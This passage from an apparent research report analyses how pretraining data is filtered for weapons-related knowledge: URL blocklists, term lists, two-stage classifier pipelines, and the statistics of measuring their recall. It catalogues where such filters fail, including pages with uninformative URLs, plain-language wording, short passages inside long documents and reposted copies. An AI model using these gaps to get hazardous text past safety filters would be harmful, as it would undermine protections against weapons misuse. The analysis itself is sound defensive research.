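The developers chose the filter's words by reading samples of the data, using ToxicBERT, a classifier for abusive text, to find pages with unusually high scores. This let them use a classifier to write the rules without running it on the whole corpus.

In FLUX, the three word lists together removed about a quarter as many documents as UT1 did. FLUX reports that UT1 removed 16.75 million tokens, or 0.26%, but that is only 0.004% of the starting total of 424.9 billion. The percentages for the other address rules are too high by about the same factor. All the percentages, including UT1's, fit a total of roughly 6.4 billion tokens, so the researchers most likely measured the address rules on a smaller sample.

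Matching words in URLs would be a weak way to filter out weapons knowledge, because a URL reveals a page's subject only if the site includes it there. For example, a rule that blocks URLs containing "anthrax" would reject a hypothetical public-health page at `/anthrax/vaccination-advice` but keep a laboratory protocol at `/node/48213`.

### UT1's category for dangerous material

UT1 has a category called `dangerous_material`, for sites that describe how to make bombs and other dangerous things. *UT1 Blacklists* (olbat, 2017) is a copy of the list that synchronises with the original once a day. In October 2024 the category had 50 entries, compared with 304 for hacking, 1,066 for drugs and 4,642,992 for adult content. No category was specifically for biological or chemical weapons.

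Software for filtering a home or office network offers the category as an option. The configuration file of OpenWrt, an operating system for routers, includes it alongside hacking and pornography. The builders of text corpora have mostly ignored it:

| Project | UT1 categories used | Dangerous material? |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | Ten, including adult, phishing, gambling, file hosting and hate | No |
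| OSCAR | Adult, as a label only | No |
| Octen-WebGR | Adult, malware, phishing, cryptojacking and stalkerware | No |
| Japanese web corpus | Not specified | Unclear |
| FLUX | Adult (main text) or any category (appendix) | Unclear |

FLUX's main text, which mentions only adult sites, is more plausible than its appendix, which describes rejecting every domain in any UT1 category. UT1 also has categories for newspapers, banks, sports and cooking, and one for educational sites that French libraries may want to allow. Removing all of these would be strange for a pipeline designed to keep as much good text as possible.

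Switching on the category would be easy but would probably remove very little. Fifty sites are a tiny part of the web, and the bomb-making sites a school wants to block are different from the scientific literature that worries biosecurity researchers. A public list of this kind can also help people find such sites.

Restricted sharing would avoid that problem. *Octen-WebGR* notes that child-protection organisations share lists of abuse material through partnerships instead of publishing them. Developers could do the same with a list of weapons-related sites, if someone compiled one.

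### Limits of source exclusion

Even a complete list of dangerous sites would miss dangerous pages on reputable ones. A virology paper containing a method that a developer wants to exclude is probably on the website of a journal, a university or a government library. The developer would have to either keep the paper or remove the whole site.

Penedo and colleagues also excluded a second set of domains from RefinedWeb, including Wikipedia, GitHub and `ncbi.nlm.nih.gov`, the United States government site that hosts PubMed. The WMDP proxy papers come from PubMed, so excluding this one site probably removed more of that kind of biology than UT1's dangerous-material category could. It also removed ordinary medical research. The researchers excluded these domains to avoid duplicates, not for safety, because they expected developers to combine RefinedWeb with curated collections that already included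 them. Combining the datasets this way would put the biology papers back.

Blocking an address also doesn't exclude copies of its documents on other sites. If even one unlisted site in the corpus reposts a document, a language model can still learn from it.

Most pipelines search for duplicates, but RefinedWeb and FLUX both do so after checking addresses. By then the program has deleted the version on the listed site, so it can't compare it with copies on other sites. A developer could avoid this by keeping the text of excluded pages until the duplicate search is over, and then deleting anything that closely matches it. This would make address filtering slower, because the program would have to extract the text of pages it was going to reject.

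### What model developers disclose

The descriptions of RefinedWeb and FLUX are unusually full, so the survey by Stranisci and Hardmeier gives a better idea of what is typical. They chose reports mainly from models on six public leaderboards, and the most recent models in their table of eight strategies date from 2024.

| Strategy | What the developer does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Trains only on trusted collections, such as Wikipedia | BERT, RoBERTa |
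| Document seeding | Selects pages by an outside signal, such as votes on Reddit | GPT-3 |
| Quality-based | Removes pages that differ too much from a trusted collection | GPT-3, Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Removes text that a classifier scores as toxic | Qwen, OLMo |
| Rule-based | Applies word lists or other fixed rules | T5, Falcon, Gemma |
| URL blacklist | Excludes listed websites | Falcon |
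| Human in the loop | Has people choose sources or label text | BLOOM, LaMDA |
| Safety policy | Removes or labels text according to its own policy | Gemini, Llama 3 |

The first three strategies select for quality and remove hazardous text only by accident. Only three entries in the table involve fixed rules, and of these only Falcon, which was trained on RefinedWeb, has a domain list. The table lists no filtering strategy for another ten models, including DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and Mixtral, though their developers may have filtered the data without reporting it.

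The reports that mention filtering vary greatly in detail. Penedo and colleagues name their source, categories and matching rules, and give the result of a check. Google's report on Gemma mentions "both heuristics and model-based classifiers", which indicates that some fixed rules exist but not what they match. Its report on Gemini refers only to safety filtering based on the company's policies, which could mean rules, classifiers or both.

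Stranisci and Hardmeier see a trend towards less openness. The developers of early models such as BERT paid little attention to harmful text. After an influential critique of large language models in 2021, several developers published their filters and sometimes the filtered data. More recent reports tend to be generic, and few developers release the programs they used. Stranisci and Hardmeier connect this with a shift in interest towards post-training safeguards.

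The recent *Beam Model Technical Report* summarises part of the developers' safety work as "pretraining data filtering for harmful content", but the details cover only duplicates, personal data and sexual material. A reader who saw only the summary might reasonably assume that harmful content included weapons knowledge. The report also does not specify whether the automated filters are rules or classifiers.

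Data filtering is now a recognised safeguard against weapons misuse. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists it as a common way to keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review by Isabella Duan and colleagues (August 2026), covers misuse involving cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. It lists five current safeguards, which are pretraining data filtering, post-training, monitoring, access control and pre-release evaluations.

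A general statement that a developer filters hazardous text omits the most important facts, including how the filter works and which parts of the training data it covers. A developer that uses UT1's 50-site category and one that runs a classifier over every page could both truthfully report that they had filtered their data for weapons-related material. A domain list cannot filter books or licensed journals, because they have no web address to check.

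*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* argues that the value of data filtering depends on whether it reliably and demonstrably reduces risk. Outsiders can judge that only if developers publish measurements.

Developers have a good reason not to publish full lists of weapons-related terms or websites, because the lists would help people find such material. O'Brien and colleagues printed only a small sample of theirs. Developers could still report the type of rule, the parts of the corpus it covered, the share of documents it removed and its recall on a standard set of proxy documents. These details would not help anyone find dangerous text, and they would let outsiders distinguish a serious filter from a token one.

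## What a cheap first pass can do, by calculation

A developer who knows a term list's recall and the share of documents it flags can calculate most of what the list would gain or lose as a first-pass filter. Doctors face the same problem when they combine two tests for one disease, and *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025) gives the formulas.

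### Two filters in series

Two-stage filtering deletes a hazardous document only if both filters flag it, so their recalls multiply:

pipeline recall = list recall × classifier recall on the hazardous documents that the list flags

With a list recall of 98% and a classifier recall of 95%, the pipeline catches 0.98 × 0.95, or 93%, of the hazardous documents. With a list recall of 80%, it catches only 76%, because the list misses 200 of every 1,000 hazardous documents and the classifier misses 40 more. Even a perfect classifier would raise the total only to 80%.

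Lowering the score at which the classifier flags a document can raise the pipeline's recall, but only up to the same limit, the list's recall. O'Brien and colleagues tried two thresholds. At 0.5, the pipeline removed 2.02% of the annealing documents. At 0.0105, it removed 4.96%, more than half of the 9.36% that the list had flagged.

The formula is exact only if the developer measures the classifier's recall on documents the first pass flagged. Using its recall on all hazardous documents assumes that the two filters make unrelated errors, which is unlikely, since both probably find documents in plain words harder to catch than documents full of technical terms. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medicine, where a second test that tends to agree with the first has a higher recall among the patients the first one flagged and a lower recall among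 those it missed.

This makes little difference to recall. Böttcher and colleagues use inequalities that hold however the two tests are related. By these inequalities, if the tests have recalls of 80% and 95%, the pipeline's recall is between 75% and 80%.

### Two filters in parallel

If a flag from either filter is enough to delete a document, a hazardous document remains only when both filters miss it. If the filters' errors are independent, recalls of 80% and 95% give a combined recall of 1 − (0.20 × 0.05), or 99%. However, this rule also deletes every harmless document that either filter flags.

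*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a stool test that detected 9 of 10 bowel cancers and wrongly flagged 129 of 1,299 people without cancer. If doctors ran the test twice and counted one positive result as enough, and if the errors in the two runs were unrelated, the calculated recall would rise from 90% to 99%. The false-positive rate would almost double, from 9.9% to 18.9%.

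Rare hazards make the trade much worse. Take again the invented corpus of a million documents, a thousand of them hazardous, and the list that flags 90% of the hazardous documents and 5% of the harmless ones. Add a classifier with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If their errors are unrelated, the results are:

| Arrangement | Hazardous documents deleted | Harmless documents deleted | Precision |
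|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Classifier alone | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Series (both must flag) | 855 | about 500 | 63% |
| Parallel (either may flag) | 995 | about 59,440 | 1.6% |

Adding the list in parallel catches 45 hazardous documents that the classifier misses, but it also deletes about 49,450 more harmless ones, or about 1,100 for each extra hazardous document caught. Precision would rise only if the documents the list adds were hazardous more often than those the classifier already flags. A short list of names that rarely occur in harmless text might meet that condition. Chen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding their list of named entities in this way. They suggest that their classifier was already catching much of the same text.

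The 63% precision for the series arrangement is optimistic because a harmless virology lecture can easily trigger both filters through its vocabulary. In the worst case, all 9,990 harmless documents that the classifier wrongly flags also contain listed terms, so the pipeline deletes them all and its precision falls to about 8%. A developer therefore has to measure the precision of the whole pipeline rather than calculate it from separate tests of the two stages.

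### Why precision is so low

The precision of a single filter depends on its recall, its false-positive rate and the base rate:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

For a list with 98% recall, this gives:

| Base rate | False-positive rate 8% | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 50% | 91% |
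| 0.1% | 1.2% | 8.9% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.0% | 8.9% |

When a high-recall list has a false-positive rate equal to the base rate of hazardous documents, its precision is about one half, meaning about half the documents it flags are hazardous. If one document in 10,000 is hazardous, most flagged documents will be harmless once the list flags more than about one in 10,000 harmless documents. Few lists of ordinary scientific vocabulary could keep their false-positive rate that low.

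The Deep Ignorance corpus appears to be near the top left of the table. The list flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and the classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, confirmed 0.94% of all documents as hazardous. If we treat the classifier's decisions as correct, which is only a rough guide, about 11% of the flagged documents were hazardous and the list flagged about 7.5% of the harmless ones. "Hazardous" here means similar to the proxy documents. Text that would directly help someone build a weapon must be much rarer, so a list aimed only at that text would have far lower precision at the same false-positive rate.

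### What the first pass saves

A list with 11% precision may still be useful if it reduces how much text the classifier has to check. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article about tropical diseases, describes the same reasoning in medicine. Doctors usually start with a test that misses very few infections, then use a more expensive and more specific test only on people who test positive.

The list flagged 8.42% of O'Brien and colleagues' 409.9 million pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million. They estimate that their classifier, a version of ModernBERT-Large with 395 million parameters, used 6.92 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) on the flagged documents, while training the language model used 3.14 × 10²².

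| Classifier reads | FLOPs | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The 8.42% of documents that the list flagged | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 0.2% |
| Every document | 8.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6% |

The second row is the first divided by 0.0842, which assumes flagged documents are as long as the rest. If so, the list reduced the classifier's work by a factor of twelve and saved about 2.4% of training compute.

O'Brien and colleagues give a higher figure for filtering, 0.83% of training compute. They attribute all of it to the classifier in their main text, but their appendix breakdown shows that running the much larger Llama models to prepare the list and the classifier's training examples used about two-thirds of it. A developer would have to do most of that preparation even without a first pass, because the classifier needs training examples.

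The published figure also seems to be based on documents of equal length. Multiplying the classifier's parameters by 8.42% of the corpus's 500 billion tokens, and then by 4.16, gives almost exactly 6.92 × 10¹⁹. The 4.16 is half the 8.32 operations per parameter per token that O'Brien and colleagues measured for training, so they probably calculated the figure from the share of documents flagged instead of measuring it. If so, length doesn't affect the estimate for reading every document, but the estimate for flagged documents is too low if they are longer than average. If they are twice the average length, the classifier's share rises from 0.2% to 0.4%.

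The multiplier looks high. According to the same appendix, a model needs about two operations per parameter per token to read text, and some of the extra work in training comes from a memory-saving technique that a classifier doesn't need. At two operations per parameter per token, reading every document would take about 1.3% of the training compute instead of 2.6%.

FLOPs also leave out practical delays. O'Brien and colleagues report that a full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 AI processors. That is 2,880 processor-hours, or 18% of the 15,632 they calculate for training the model. If the processors had run as fast as they did in training, the classifier's FLOPs would have taken only about 40 processor-hours. Either the processors were idle for much of the time or the classifier ran very inefficiently, and the published figures don't show which. If the classifier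 was the slow part, running the same code on every document could have taken more than two weeks. Better code might save most of this time, but developers should time the classifier on a sample before relying on an estimate in FLOPs.

### When the saving is worth the lost recall

The first pass can only lower recall compared with running the same classifier on everything. The size of the drop depends on the list's own recall, which is hard to measure. O'Brien and colleagues found that it was about 98% on labelled documents, but it may be lower on ordinary web pages.

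Suppose the 0.94% of documents the classifier confirmed, about 3.9 million, were all the hazardous documents the list flagged. If the list had 98% recall, it missed about 79,000 others. If it had 80% recall, it missed about 960,000. A classifier that read every document would recover most of these, though perhaps not 95%, since documents without technical terms are probably harder for the classifier too. Using 2.4% more compute to recover 79,000 documents is debatable, but for 960,000 it seems worthwhile. Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by running a small classifier over the whole corpus.

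The answer also depends on the size of the two models. Both costs grow in proportion to the amount of text, so for a single pass through a corpus its length cancels out. What matters is the size of the classifier relative to the model in training. Using O'Brien and colleagues' method of counting and the same 8.42% of documents, the classifier's share of training compute would be:

| Classifier's parameters | Parameters of the model in training | Reading every document | Reading flagged documents |
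|---|---|---|---|
| 149 million | 6.9 billion | 1.0% | 0.08% |
| 395 million | 6.9 billion | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 395 million | 70 billion | 0.26% | 0.02% |
| 70 billion | 6.9 billion | 460% | 39% |

The first row uses the size of ModernBERT-base. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), which introduced ModernBERT, reports that the base version takes a little over a third as long to run as the large one. *RedSage* (2026) describes using a classifier based on ModernBERT-base to search all of FineWeb, a very large public web corpus, for cybersecurity text, so full scans with a model of this size are evidently practical. A smaller classifier may make more mistakes, which could cancel out the recall gained by dropping the list.

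For a model with 70 billion parameters, the first pass saves about a quarter of one percent of the training compute, which is a weak reason to accept any loss of recall. But in the bottom row, where a large language model judges documents, running it on the whole corpus would take too much compute, so the developer needs a first pass that takes little.

A developer could also use a looser list. Each additional percentage point of the corpus that the Deep Ignorance list escalated to the classifier would have used about 0.026% of the training compute, and a list that flagged half of all documents would still have halved the classifier's work. In single-stage filtering, such a list would remove far too much harmless text. In two-stage filtering, the classifier returns most of the harmless documents, so the list can include ambiguous words and require only one hit. The first pass doesn't have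 to be a list. Chen and colleagues also tested fastText, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of adjacent words, which needs orders of magnitude less compute than their small language model.

### Long documents get flagged by accident

The assumption of equal length is doubtful because long documents are more likely to contain a listed term. Suppose harmless text contains 0.2 accidental hits per 1,000 words, scattered at random. The number of hits in a document then follows the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare, unrelated events. If documents of a given length contain m hits on average, the chance of at least two is 1 − e⁻ᵐ(1 + m).

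| Length of harmless document | Average hits (m) | Flagged if one hit is enough | Flagged if two are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 words | 0.2 | 18% | 1.8% |
| 2,000 words | 0.4 | 33% | 6.2% |
| 5,000 words | 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 10,000 words | 2 | 86% | 59% |

Requiring a second hit cuts the errors on a short page by a factor of twenty. It hardly helps on 10,000-word papers, more than half of which the program still flags by accident. The exact percentages would differ in a real corpus because real hits are less random than this. A page about football may contain no listed terms, while a harmless page about vaccines may contain thirty. The chance of an accidental match would still rise with length.

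Because the rule flags long documents more often, it can give the second stage much more work. In a hypothetical harmless corpus where 95% of the documents have 500 words and 5% have 10,000, the two-hit rule flags 3.4% of the documents, but these contain 31% of the words. A developer who estimated the classifier's work from the share of documents flagged would underestimate it by a factor of nine. Without a second stage, the filter would delete nearly a third of the text, almost all of it from long documents.

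A density rule removes this bias. If the threshold is 2 hits per 1,000 words, a 10,000-word paper needs 20 hits to be flagged, which will practically never happen by accident when papers of that length average 2. A 500-word page needs only one, so the program would wrongly flag 9.5% of these pages unless the developer also required at least two hits.

The rule can still miss a short dangerous passage in a long document. A 300-word passage with 12 listed terms would put a 500-word page far above the threshold, but in a 10,000-word document with two accidental hits elsewhere, the same passage produces a density of only 1.4 hits per 1,000 words.

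Measurements by Rathi and Radford suggest that short passages are common, at least for medicine. In their corpus of educational web pages, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens and 37% were more than a tenth medical, which leaves about 40% with some medical text but no more than a tenth. Weapons knowledge is much rarer than medicine, so these percentages don't apply to it, but a dangerous passage could just as easily be a small part of a long document.

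Scoring a document in sections works better than either rule. If the program divides the 10,000-word document into twenty 500-word sections and flags it when any section has two hits, the chance of an accidental match falls from 59% to 9%. The 300-word passage would still trigger the rule, even if it were split between two sections, because at least one section would contain six of its terms.

The classifier can also be biased against long documents. O'Brien and colleagues split documents that were too long for their classifier to read at once, and flagged a document if any part scored above the threshold. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless parts, and its errors are independent, it will flag nearly 10% of harmless documents that have ten parts. The second stage will therefore correct fewer of the list's errors on books than on short web pages.

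### The same order for selecting text

Developers also use keywords before a classifier when they want to find useful text. In *MidTool*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected documents to teach language models to use software tools. Their first pass looked for programming terms and web addresses typical of technical documentation, and gave extra weight to text that resembled code. A fastText classifier then processed the remaining documents. Later, another keyword filter reduced the number of documents that a 235-billion-parameter model had to assess.

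Jiang and colleagues designed the first pass for high recall, as a developer filtering hazards would. But a miss mattered less for them, because their pipeline leaves out any document that the keywords don't match, and if a useful manual is lost, the model can learn much the same thing from others. A list that misses a fifth of its targets might be adequate for collecting manuals, but in a hazard filter it would leave a fifth of the dangerous documents in the training data.

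## Tests on labelled documents

These calculations need a figure for the list's recall, and getting one means running the list on documents whose correct label is already known. O'Brien and colleagues did this for the Deep Ignorance list with two versions of a test set:

| Test set | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP papers and rewrites of them | 98.02% | 58.28% | 73.10% | 68.75% |
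| The same, plus web pages | 98.21% | 44.02% | 60.80% | 54.73% |

The researchers conclude that the list probably catches the vast majority of proxy documents. Their test supports this well for scientific papers. However, it provides almost no evidence for web pages, which make up the whole pretraining corpus, because of how they chose the web pages they added.

### What the test set contains

| | Hazardous (proxy) | Harmless |
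|---|---|---|
| Original papers | 2,444 | 7,483 |
| Rewrites | 7,338 | 5,401 |
| Web pages | 1,027 | 6,637 |
| Total | 10,809 | 19,521 |

The rewrites are meant to test the list on text other than journal prose. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, turned each proxy paper into a lecture transcript, an exam and an article, and did the same for a sample of the general biology papers. The researchers kept every rewrite in the same split as its source, so the test set contained no version of a paper used to build the filter. Llama 3.3 70B labelled the web pages. It had also proposed and approved the list's terms, so its labels may miss some of the same hazardous text that the list misses.

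Most of the harmless originals are general biology papers. The building, tuning and test splits contain 74,016 harmless originals in total, but WMDP has only 66,360 general biology papers. The rest are presumably the WMDP documents on cybersecurity, economics, physics and other subjects, which O'Brien and colleagues also used as harmless examples.

Recall would be inflated if the test papers had contributed terms to the list. The main text describes extracting terms from all 24,453 proxy papers, which would include the test papers. The appendix describes using only the 15,231 papers set aside for building the filter. The appendix is probably right, because it is more specific and its number matches the table of splits. Even then, the test papers come from the same collection and cover the same topics as the papers that supplied the terms.

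The rewrites only partly solve this. A model that turns a virology paper into a lecture will probably keep the names of the viruses and the methods, which a person explaining the same work on a forum might leave out.

### What the percentages imply

The first test set has 9,782 hazardous documents. A recall of 98.02% means the list flagged 9,588 of them and missed 194. If those 9,588 were 58.28% of everything flagged, the list flagged about 16,452 documents in total, about 6,864 of which were harmless. The set has 12,884 harmless documents, so the false-positive rate was about 53%.

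The 53% rate is far above the 7.5% estimated earlier for the web corpus, because most of the harmless documents here are about biology. For the biology documents alone, the rate is probably a little higher, since a list of virology terms is unlikely to flag many documents about economics.

The precision of 58% is only 15 points higher than that of a filter that flagged everything, because 43% of the documents in the first set are hazardous. Accuracy, the share of all documents sorted correctly, is even less useful here because it gives equal weight to missed hazards and wrongly flagged papers. A filter that flagged nothing would therefore score 64% on the second set, ten points higher than the list.

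The recall figure for papers and rewrites is more reliable. O'Brien and colleagues don't report recall separately for each format, but there were only 194 misses across the four formats, each of which has about 2,450 hazardous documents. If all the misses had been in one format, such as exams, recall on that format would still have been about 92%.

The second test set adds 1,027 hazardous web pages, for a total of 10,809 hazardous documents. A recall of 98.21% means the list flagged 10,615 or 10,616 of these. Papers and rewrites account for 9,588 of the flagged documents, which leaves at least 1,027, so the list must have flagged every hazardous web page.

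The harmless web pages show the same pattern. A precision of 44.02% implies about 13,500 harmless documents flagged, roughly 6,635 more than in the first set, and the researchers had added 6,637. Within rounding, the list flagged all of those too. (The published accuracy figures are about 0.1 points lower than these counts imply, so the number of documents scored may have differed slightly from the table. The difference is too small to affect the argument.)

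O'Brien and colleagues asked Llama to label about 75,000 web pages "escalated by the block list". Because the list had already flagged all of these pages, hazardous and harmless alike, the labels cannot be used to measure how well it separates the two.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test only to patients who tested positive on a quick screening test. Nobody finds the infections that the screening test missed, so its recall appears to be perfect. Similarly, adding the web pages raised the list's measured recall from 98.02% to 98.21% without providing any information about its true recall.

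If the labelled pages are a fair sample of those the list flagged, they give a good estimate of its precision on real web text. Llama labelled 8,538 of the 74,865 pages across the three splits as hazardous, or 11.4%. This is close to the 11% calculated earlier from the classifier's decisions, but the two figures are not independent, because the classifier was trained partly on these labels. A developer planning to use such a list should expect a precision near 11%, because the 58% and 44% depend on the proportions in which the researchers mixed their test documents.

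At that precision, the list flagged about 3.9 million hazardous pages, the same as the earlier estimate, and passed 375.4 million pages. Recall on the web depends on how many of the passed pages are hazardous, and the published test is compatible with very different rates. Recall is 99% if one in 10,000 of the passed pages is hazardous, 91% if one in 1,000 is, and 51% if one in 100 is.

Audits commonly check only the documents that a filter flagged. Chen and colleagues reviewed samples flagged by their filters and found that the samples matched the material they wanted to remove, which is evidence only about precision. In a similar audit of a classifier for harmful text, described in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model relabel 975 documents that the classifier had put in its most severe category. The model agreed with the classifier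 on 2.7% of them. They also relabelled 1,000 documents from the next two categories down. All of these documents were above the threshold for treating a document as harmful, and Minder and colleagues state that the audit shows low precision but does not measure what the classifier missed.

### Sampling the pages that the list passed

The remedy is to label a random sample of unflagged pages as well. Lawyers face the same problem when they must hand over every relevant document in a large archive. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of how the eDiscovery industry uses statistics, stresses that recall is the share of all relevant documents in the entire collection that were found, by whatever search method.

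Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, sets out the calculation. An evaluator draws one random sample from the flagged documents and another from the unflagged ones, labels both, and scales each result up:

estimated recall = F × f ÷ (F × f + U × u)

Here F and U are the numbers of flagged and unflagged documents in the corpus, and f and u are the hazardous shares of the two samples. For the Deep Ignorance list, F, U and f are known, at least approximately, but u is unknown.

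Estimating u takes a large sample, because hazardous pages are probably rare among those the list passed. If one page in n is hazardous, an evaluator has to label about 3n pages for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The table applies this to the Deep Ignorance corpus. The last column assumes a hazard 100 times rarer than the proxy documents, which may be closer to the frequency of text that would directly help someone build a weapon.

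| True recall on web pages | Hazardous share of unflagged pages | Unflagged pages to label | Same, for a hazard 100 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 380 | 1,100 | 114,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 860 | 2,600 | 257,000 |
| 98% | 1 in 4,700 | 14,000 | 1.4 million |
| 99% | 1 in 9,400 | 28,000 | 2.8 million |

An evaluator who labelled 2,600 random unflagged pages and found nothing hazardous could therefore be fairly confident that the list's recall on proxy material was above 90%. Those pages would have been a small addition to the 75,000 that O'Brien and colleagues labelled.

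Finding no missed hazardous pages sets only a lower limit on recall, and a proper estimate requires finding some. If true recall was 98%, labelling another 75,000 pages, this time only unflagged ones, should have turned up about 16 hazardous pages, enough to place recall between roughly 97% and 99%.

Label errors would then be the main difficulty. If Llama mislabelled one harmless page in 1,000 as hazardous, the sample would contain 75 false hits alongside the 16 real ones, and recall would appear to be about 90%. An expert could correct this by reading the 90 or so pages Llama marked as hazardous. Hazardous pages that Llama missed would be much harder to find, and they may well be the ones written in plain language, which the list also misses.

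### Samples that are too small

A small sample can be worse than none because small samples tend to overestimate a filter's recall. In an example from Webber, a search returns 2,000 documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and misses 3,000 relevant documents among the 100,000 it doesn't return. The true recall is 25%. If an evaluator samples 100 documents from each group, the estimate is 31% on average, and about one time in 20 it is 100% because the sample of unreturned documents contains nothing relevant. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own search therefore have an incentive to keep the sample small.

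Standard sample sizes from other fields can mislead for the same reason. Legal reviewers measure elusion, the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the industry on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. An error of two percentage points on the pages that the Deep Ignorance list passed would amount to 7.5 million pages, nearly twice as many as the hazardous pages it flagged.

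The margin of error is largest, at two points, when the share is near one half. If 2,399 unflagged pages contained no hazardous ones, the hazardous share would very likely be below 0.125%, and the list's recall on proxy material would be at least 89%. For a hazard 100 times rarer, the same result would show only that recall was above 8%.

An evaluator can learn more from the same number of labels by sampling some groups of pages more heavily. Webber recommends this when the share of relevant documents differs between groups. The Deep Ignorance rule flags a page only if it contains at least two listed terms, so pages with exactly one are an obvious group to sample heavily. If these pages made up a tenth of the unflagged pages but nine-tenths of the missed hazardous ones, a page drawn from this group would be nine times as likely to be a miss as one drawn at random from all unflagged pages.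 The evaluator would still have to sample pages with no listed terms, because those would reveal hazardous terms missing from the list.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined text that filters had not flagged, though none of the filters was a weapons list. They ran two word lists (a list of slurs and the C4 bad-words list) and two toxicity classifiers on sentences from a web crawl. They then gave 257,210 sentences that none of the four had flagged to three guardrail models, which are language models trained to recognise unsafe text. The guardrail models classified between 1.5% and 4.2% of these sentences as unsafe. For one of them, Llama-Guard, 6.7% of the unsafe classifications were in a category for indiscriminate weapons.

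The guardrails make many errors, so these percentages are not a miss rate. Two annotators read 500 sentences, chosen to include many on which the systems disagreed, and would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The design is still the right one for a hazard list if people with the relevant expertise check the hits.

### The list for text about misaligned AI

The 100% recall figure for the hand-made list in *Alignment Pretraining* is a target, not a test result. The researchers labelled 529 documents. Some had nothing to do with AI, some discussed it neutrally, and a few showed it behaving well. The other 230 were documents the list was meant to catch, which covered misaligned AI and, more broadly, intelligent non-human beings in conflict with people.

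The researchers evaluated the list on the same documents that guided its design, so its 100% recall on the 230 targets is weak evidence of its recall on documents they had not seen. Anyone can reach 100% this way by adding a word from each missed document, and the list has 685 terms, about three for every target. The same score on a fresh random sample of 230 targets would have shown with 95% confidence that recall was above 98.7%.

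The choice of documents adds a second bias in the same direction. Many came from a search of the web corpus for science-fiction terms, and most of the rest came from a collection of AI safety literature and from LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. A list containing "Skynet" and "HAL 9000" will do well on pages found by such a search. A story about a scheming machine with an invented name that uses none of the usual terms was less likely to enter the test set and is also less likely to match the list. This resembles the Deep Ignorance problem, although here the search terms and the final list were not identical.

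An evaluator could calculate a false-positive rate from the 299 documents that were not targets, but the rate would depend on whether flagged neutral articles about AI counted as errors. The list is also supposed to remove most general discussion of AI, so flagging these articles could be considered correct.

These problems don't undermine the researchers' experiment, which needed a corpus with much less text about AI but not an exact recall figure. A developer who wanted to rely on the list as a safeguard could fix them by labelling a new set of documents, found without using keywords, and running the finished list on it once.

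### Other published scores

Few developers have published test scores for other hazard term lists. Chen and colleagues measured F1 scores for all of their CBRN filters except the list of named entities, because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm. That is a fair reason not to compare its recall with that of the other filters, but its precision would still have been informative.

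Their test documents were also artificial. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote the hazardous ones by answering WMDP questions, and Claude wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. The classifier with the highest score on this set, 0.96, did not improve the filter when they added it as a second step on real pretraining data. They suggest this was because real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. A classifier that scores well on labelled documents may therefore not work as well on the corpus, even when the labels are correct.

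The most recent comparable figures are for a classifier-based filter for medical text in *DETER* (2026), a study of models that resist tampering. The filter scores every document and removes the highest-scoring ones until they account for 20% of the corpus's tokens. On labelled test documents, it removed 99% of the medical ones with a precision of 0.45.

Those numbers are close to the Deep Ignorance list's 98% and 44%, but precision is not comparable across test sets. The more useful result is that the threshold with the best F1 score would have left 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so a developer who tunes a hazard filter to maximise it may miss far more hazardous documents than intended.

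## Hazardous text that term lists miss

The Deep Ignorance list caught about 98% of the labelled papers and rewrites, but O'Brien and colleagues did not measure its recall on the web corpus. A list can miss a hazardous page because the author chose other words, wrote the listed words in another form, wrote too little to trigger the rule, or wrote in another language. Most of the evidence about these failures comes from research on text search, much of it done for lawyers.

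### Different words for the same thing

*The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) studied the words people spontaneously choose for things in five areas, including text-editing commands and recipes. In every area, two people favoured the same word less than 20% of the time. A system that recognised only one word for each thing would therefore fail most new users.

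Their remedy was to store many alternative words. Durusau, who writes a blog about differences in naming, quotes their finding that rich lists of alternatives made people three to five times as likely to succeed. Even with 20 synonyms stored for a command, people's choices matched one of them only about 80% of the time.

A hazard list with thousands of terms resembles this remedy, but somebody still has to find the right alternatives. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, showed how hard that is. They tested STAIRS, IBM's full-text search program, on just under 40,000 documents that a company had gathered to defend a lawsuit. Two of the company's lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two experienced paralegals turned these into searches. The lawyers read the results and could ask for any number of further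 searches. They stopped only when they believed they had more than 75% of the relevant documents.

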